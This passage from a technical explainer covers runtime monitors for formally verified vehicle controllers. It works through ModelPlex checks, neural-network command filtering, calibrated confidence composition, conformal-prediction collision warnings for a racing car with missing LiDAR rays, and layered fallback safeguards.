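The controller monitor checks a command before it takes effect. It permits acceleration if the car could accelerate for T seconds and still stop in time:

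o − p > vT + ½(A + D)T² + (v + (A + D)T)² / (2(B − D)).

It permits braking if o − p > v² / (2(B − D)). For example, at 10 m/s with A = 2 m/s², B = 6 m/s², D = 1 m/s² and T = 0.5 seconds, the car may accelerate if the obstacle is more than 18.6 m away, and must brake if it is between 10 and 18.6 m away. The proof no longer applies below 10 m.

The model monitor checks afterwards whether the car moved as the equations predict. If the car chose acceleration a and t seconds have passed, some permitted d must satisfy

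v⁺ = v + (a + d)t

p⁺ = p + vt + ½(a + d)t².

After braking from 10 m/s for half a second, the car should be travelling at between 6.5 and 7.5 m/s. If its speed is 9 m/s, no permitted disturbance could have caused the difference, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Fulton and Platzer's formula treats d as known, although a car can't measure it directly. Mitsch and Platzer later extended their method to such cases in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018). The monitor must also tolerate sensor errors, or it will raise false alarms. If each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.3 m/s, the monitor must accept any reading between 5.9 and 8.1 m/s. A car that brakes at only 4 m/s² could then pass, although the proof requires at least 5.

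If every pair of measurements passes, then by induction the car has only been in states the model can reach, all of which are safe by the theorem. The proof therefore covers the drive so far, but it covers the next half-second only if the car keeps moving as modelled.

The five-segment proof of the racing car would allow a similar check at each joint, where the car must be inside the next segment's pre-region. This could help with the 100-degree turn that the proof leaves out, because the guarantee applies again if the car comes out of the turn inside the next pre-region. But the check needs very accurate measurements. If the position estimate can be wrong by 5 cm, it can never confirm that the car is inside a band 8 cm wide.

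### Filtering a neural network's commands

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes placing a ModelPlex monitor between the controller and the motors or brakes. If the monitor rejects a command, a safe fallback replaces it. Simplex, an older design, also checks an unverified controller's decisions, but a ModelPlex monitor comes with a correctness proof and checks the physics too.

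*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* compares two ways of filtering the highway network's choices. One follows *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) and brakes whenever the network's highest-rated action fails the check. The other, justified speculative control, goes through the network's three possible actions and takes the highest-rated one that passes.

Without a filter, the network crashed in almost every run with a hard-braking front car. With either filter, it never crashed in 1,000 such runs, and its average driving score rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The network's actions still differed between the filters. It held its speed in 6.3% of time steps with the second filter and never did with the first.

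These results provide little evidence about checking assumptions, because the researchers had to remove most of the model monitor. Justified speculative control normally restricts the network only while the vehicle moves as modelled. The simulator differed so much from the model that this rule would have lifted the restriction in most situations. The researchers therefore checked only whether the cars' positions and speeds satisfied the proof's invariant, and they had to widen the permitted speeds even for that. The absence of crashes is good evidence that the controller check works in a simulator where braking usually behaves as the proof assumes.

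Bohrer and colleagues also generate the program that runs on the vehicle and prove it correct. The proof covers the program's computer arithmetic, so it deals with the rounding problem for the monitor. They tested the program on ordinary robot hardware. The highway study used a Python version without these guarantees.

### Combining several uncertain checks

A monitor often can't determine for certain whether an assumption holds. If a car estimates its own position, for example, the monitor may only be able to establish that the car probably started inside the verified set. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives each assumption its own monitor, whose output between 0 and 1 estimates the probability that the assumption holds. It then combines the outputs into one confidence value for the whole proof.

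Checking the assumptions while the vehicle drives requires calibrated monitors. Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds. It is calibrated if the assumption holds in 80% of the cases where the estimate is 0.8, and likewise for every other value. Ruchkin and colleagues adjust each monitor using recorded runs in which they know whether the assumption held. These recordings must include violations of the assumption.

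If a proof needs two assumptions, the simplest way to combine their monitors' outputs is to multiply them. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, which is the exact probability that both assumptions hold if the monitors are calibrated and the assumptions fail independently. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80.

Violations that share a cause tend to happen together, so two assumptions with such violations both hold more often than the product of their probabilities suggests. Assuming independence therefore seems cautious for a proof that needs both assumptions, although Ruchkin and colleagues consider it cautious except when violations share a cause. A shared cause is dangerous when a proof needs only one of two redundant sensors to work. If the sensors work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, independence gives a 0.98 probability that at least one works,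 but the true figure is 0.90 if the weaker sensor works only when the better one does.

They also prove a lower bound that allows for imperfect calibration. Let e₁ and e₂ be the monitors' largest calibration errors, and let x be the product of their outputs. Neither output exceeds 1, so each is at least x. The chance that both assumptions hold is then at least

(x − e₁)(x − e₂),

provided x is at least as large as both errors. The theorem requires the assumptions to be independent for a given value of the product. It also requires that the product contains no information about an assumption beyond what that assumption's own monitor provides. The vehicle is safe whenever both assumptions hold, so the same figure is a lower bound on the chance of safety. For x = 0.9 and errors of 0.05, it is 72%.

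The tests used two simulated systems. The first was Mountain Car, with noisy sensors and a hill that was sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. The second was an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, with a 33% chance that a fin would jam. The table shows the probability that a monitor gives a higher output in a randomly chosen safe case than in a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 50%.

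| Monitor | Mountain Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Verified starting or current state | 70% | 80% |
| Motion fits the model | 67% | 66% |
| Product of the two | 78% | 82% |

The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle. It was also overconfident, exceeding the actual share of safe cases by about 18 percentage points in the worst band of outputs in both tests. Stricter calibration fixed this for the underwater vehicle but not for Mountain Car, where one monitor became less conservative at outputs above 0.9. The guarantee is weak for Mountain Car, where the measured calibration errors of 0.157 and 0.322 mean that a product of 0.9 guarantees only 43%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than as the final judgment of safety.

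The method predicts crashes well only if violated assumptions usually lead to failure. They usually did in these tests. When an assumption was violated, Mountain Car succeeded in 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle in 6%. The racing car's verified controllers, however, avoided the walls in most runs even with the reflective surfaces exposed, so an alarm for every missing laser ray would often have been false.

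### Predicting a collision with five rays missing

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* avoids this problem by predicting danger directly. The researchers simulated the racing car in a square of corridors 1.5 m wide, using one of the DDPG-trained networks from the hallway study. They removed three or five of its 21 rays, or added random noise of up to 0.9 or 1.0 to the readings. At each step the monitor works as follows:

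1. A neural network takes the car's last five states and predicts the next five.
2. The monitor computes the smallest predicted distance to a wall and subtracts the required 0.3 m.
3. It raises an alarm if the result is below an error limit C.
4. Once the five steps have passed, it compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts C.

The adjustment uses adaptive conformal prediction, which doesn't require new data to resemble old data. It sets C so that a share δₜ of the recorded errors exceeds it, and updates that share after every step:

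δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 (0.1 − eₜ).

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded C and 0 otherwise. Each error above C lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious, and each step without one raises δₜ by 0.0005. Nine such increases offset one decrease, so in the long run the errors exceed C in 10% of steps, regardless of how the sensors behave.

In the short run the guarantee is much weaker. After n steps, the share of excesses can be up to 21/n above the target. The simulated runs lasted at most 200 steps and monitoring began after 15, so the theorem guarantees that C holds in about 79% of steps in the longest runs. For the first 21 steps it guarantees nothing useful. The steps where C fails could also all occur at the corner, where the warning matters most.

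To reduce its errors, the monitor stores the situations it predicted badly, groups similar ones, and trains an extra predictor for each group. During a drive, it uses whichever predictor best matches the car's recent motion. In the table, a violation means coming within 0.3 m of a wall.

| Condition | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct | Average warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 90% | 56% | 4.5 |
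| Five rays missing, before extra training | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| Five rays missing, after extra training | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Noise up to 1.0, before extra training | 96% | 61% | 4.8 |
| Noise up to 1.0, after extra training | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |

The results for three missing rays and for noise up to 0.9 followed similar trends. The network predicts only five steps ahead, so the warning can't come earlier than that.

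With five rays missing, the monitor initially missed 44% of violations. Its statistical guarantee covers the average prediction error over all steps, and most steps are uneventful, so the guarantee can hold even when the monitor misses many violations. Extra training reduced the misses to 6%, but it used data from earlier drives with the same fault. The first time a car loses five rays, the miss rate would probably be closer to 44%.

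The training may also have made the predictor more pessimistic. For missing rays, the researchers weighted runs with a crash four times as heavily as other runs. The average error in predicted position fell only from 0.103 to 0.081, compared with 0.052 without a fault. A more pessimistic predictor would explain why the monitor caught so many more violations while its share of false alarms rose from 8% to 24%.

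### Ice that shows only when the car brakes

A monitor can detect missing rays before the car reaches the wall, but it can't measure the friction of road the car hasn't reached. Suppose the car in the braking example is on ice that limits both acceleration and braking to 2 m/s². While it accelerates at 2 m/s², it moves exactly as modelled and every check passes. It then starts braking from 10 m/s when the obstacle is 12 m away, which the controller monitor permits, but it needs at least 25 m to stop on the ice and hits the obstacle.

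Half a second later, the car is still moving at 9 m/s and the model monitor raises a correct alarm. The obstacle is now 7.25 m away, but the car needs 20 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 26 km/h.

Fulton and Platzer describe a method that could help, in which the vehicle starts with several models and obeys the controller monitor of every model that its measurements haven't ruled out. With one model for dry road and one for ice, the car would have to start braking at least 25 m before the obstacle unless it had already shown that it could brake harder than 2 m/s². A short brake test would show whether it could do so on the road under the tyres, but the next patch might still be icy. A car that allows for this can never rule out the ice model, so it has to drive as if every road were icy.

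### Whether a fallback exists and there is time for it

How useful an alarm is depends on which check failed. If the controller monitor rejects a command, the car can brake instead, and the proof shows that braking is safe. If the model monitor's check fails, that proof may no longer apply. On ice, for example, the fallback is still to brake, but the brakes no longer work as modelled.

When a model check fails, justified speculative control lifts its restrictions on the learning program's actions, because the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. A refined version rewards the program for reducing the difference between the model's predictions and the measurements. In experiments this quickly returned the system to states the model described, but Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that there is no safety guarantee without a bound on the deviation.

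The racing-car study measured how well the monitor predicted violations, but not whether a fallback could have prevented them. A rough calculation suggests that it often could. If a step is a tenth of a second, as in the original controller, a car moving at 2.4 m/s travels 1.14 m during the average warning of 4.75 steps. On the polyurethane tyres, with a friction coefficient of 0.75 and a delay of 80 ms, it needs about 0.6 m to stop in a straight line. With a coefficient of 0.3, it needs 1.17 m, slightly more than the distance available. Some alarms come later than average, and in a turn the tyres have less grip left for braking.

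Stopping is also not always safe. A small car in an empty hallway can stop for every false alarm with little harm, but a car that stops on a motorway could be hit by the traffic behind it.

### Monitors that depend on the same sensors

The racing-car monitor received the car's exact state and an exact map of the walls. The researchers chose this to separate monitoring from locating the car. But a real car might well locate itself with the same LiDAR that is losing rays, so the fault that endangers the car could also make the monitor's result wrong. The wall-following drone with the faulty localisation would have passed any check that used the same estimate.

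Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, see this as a general difficulty. They want simpler, well-tested components to guard the parts of a system that use machine learning, because they think it is infeasible to understand those parts well enough to rule out faults. But a guard on a self-driving car has to know where the other vehicles are, which is hard to determine without machine learning. They suggest using different kinds of components that are less likely to fail together, and dividing the operating conditions into small regions.

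They also propose several layers of safeguards, each monitored by a simpler system, ending with conventional engineering. For the racing car, the last layer could be a bumper switch that cuts the motor. The switch needs no map, position estimate or neural network, but it works only once the car has touched the wall.
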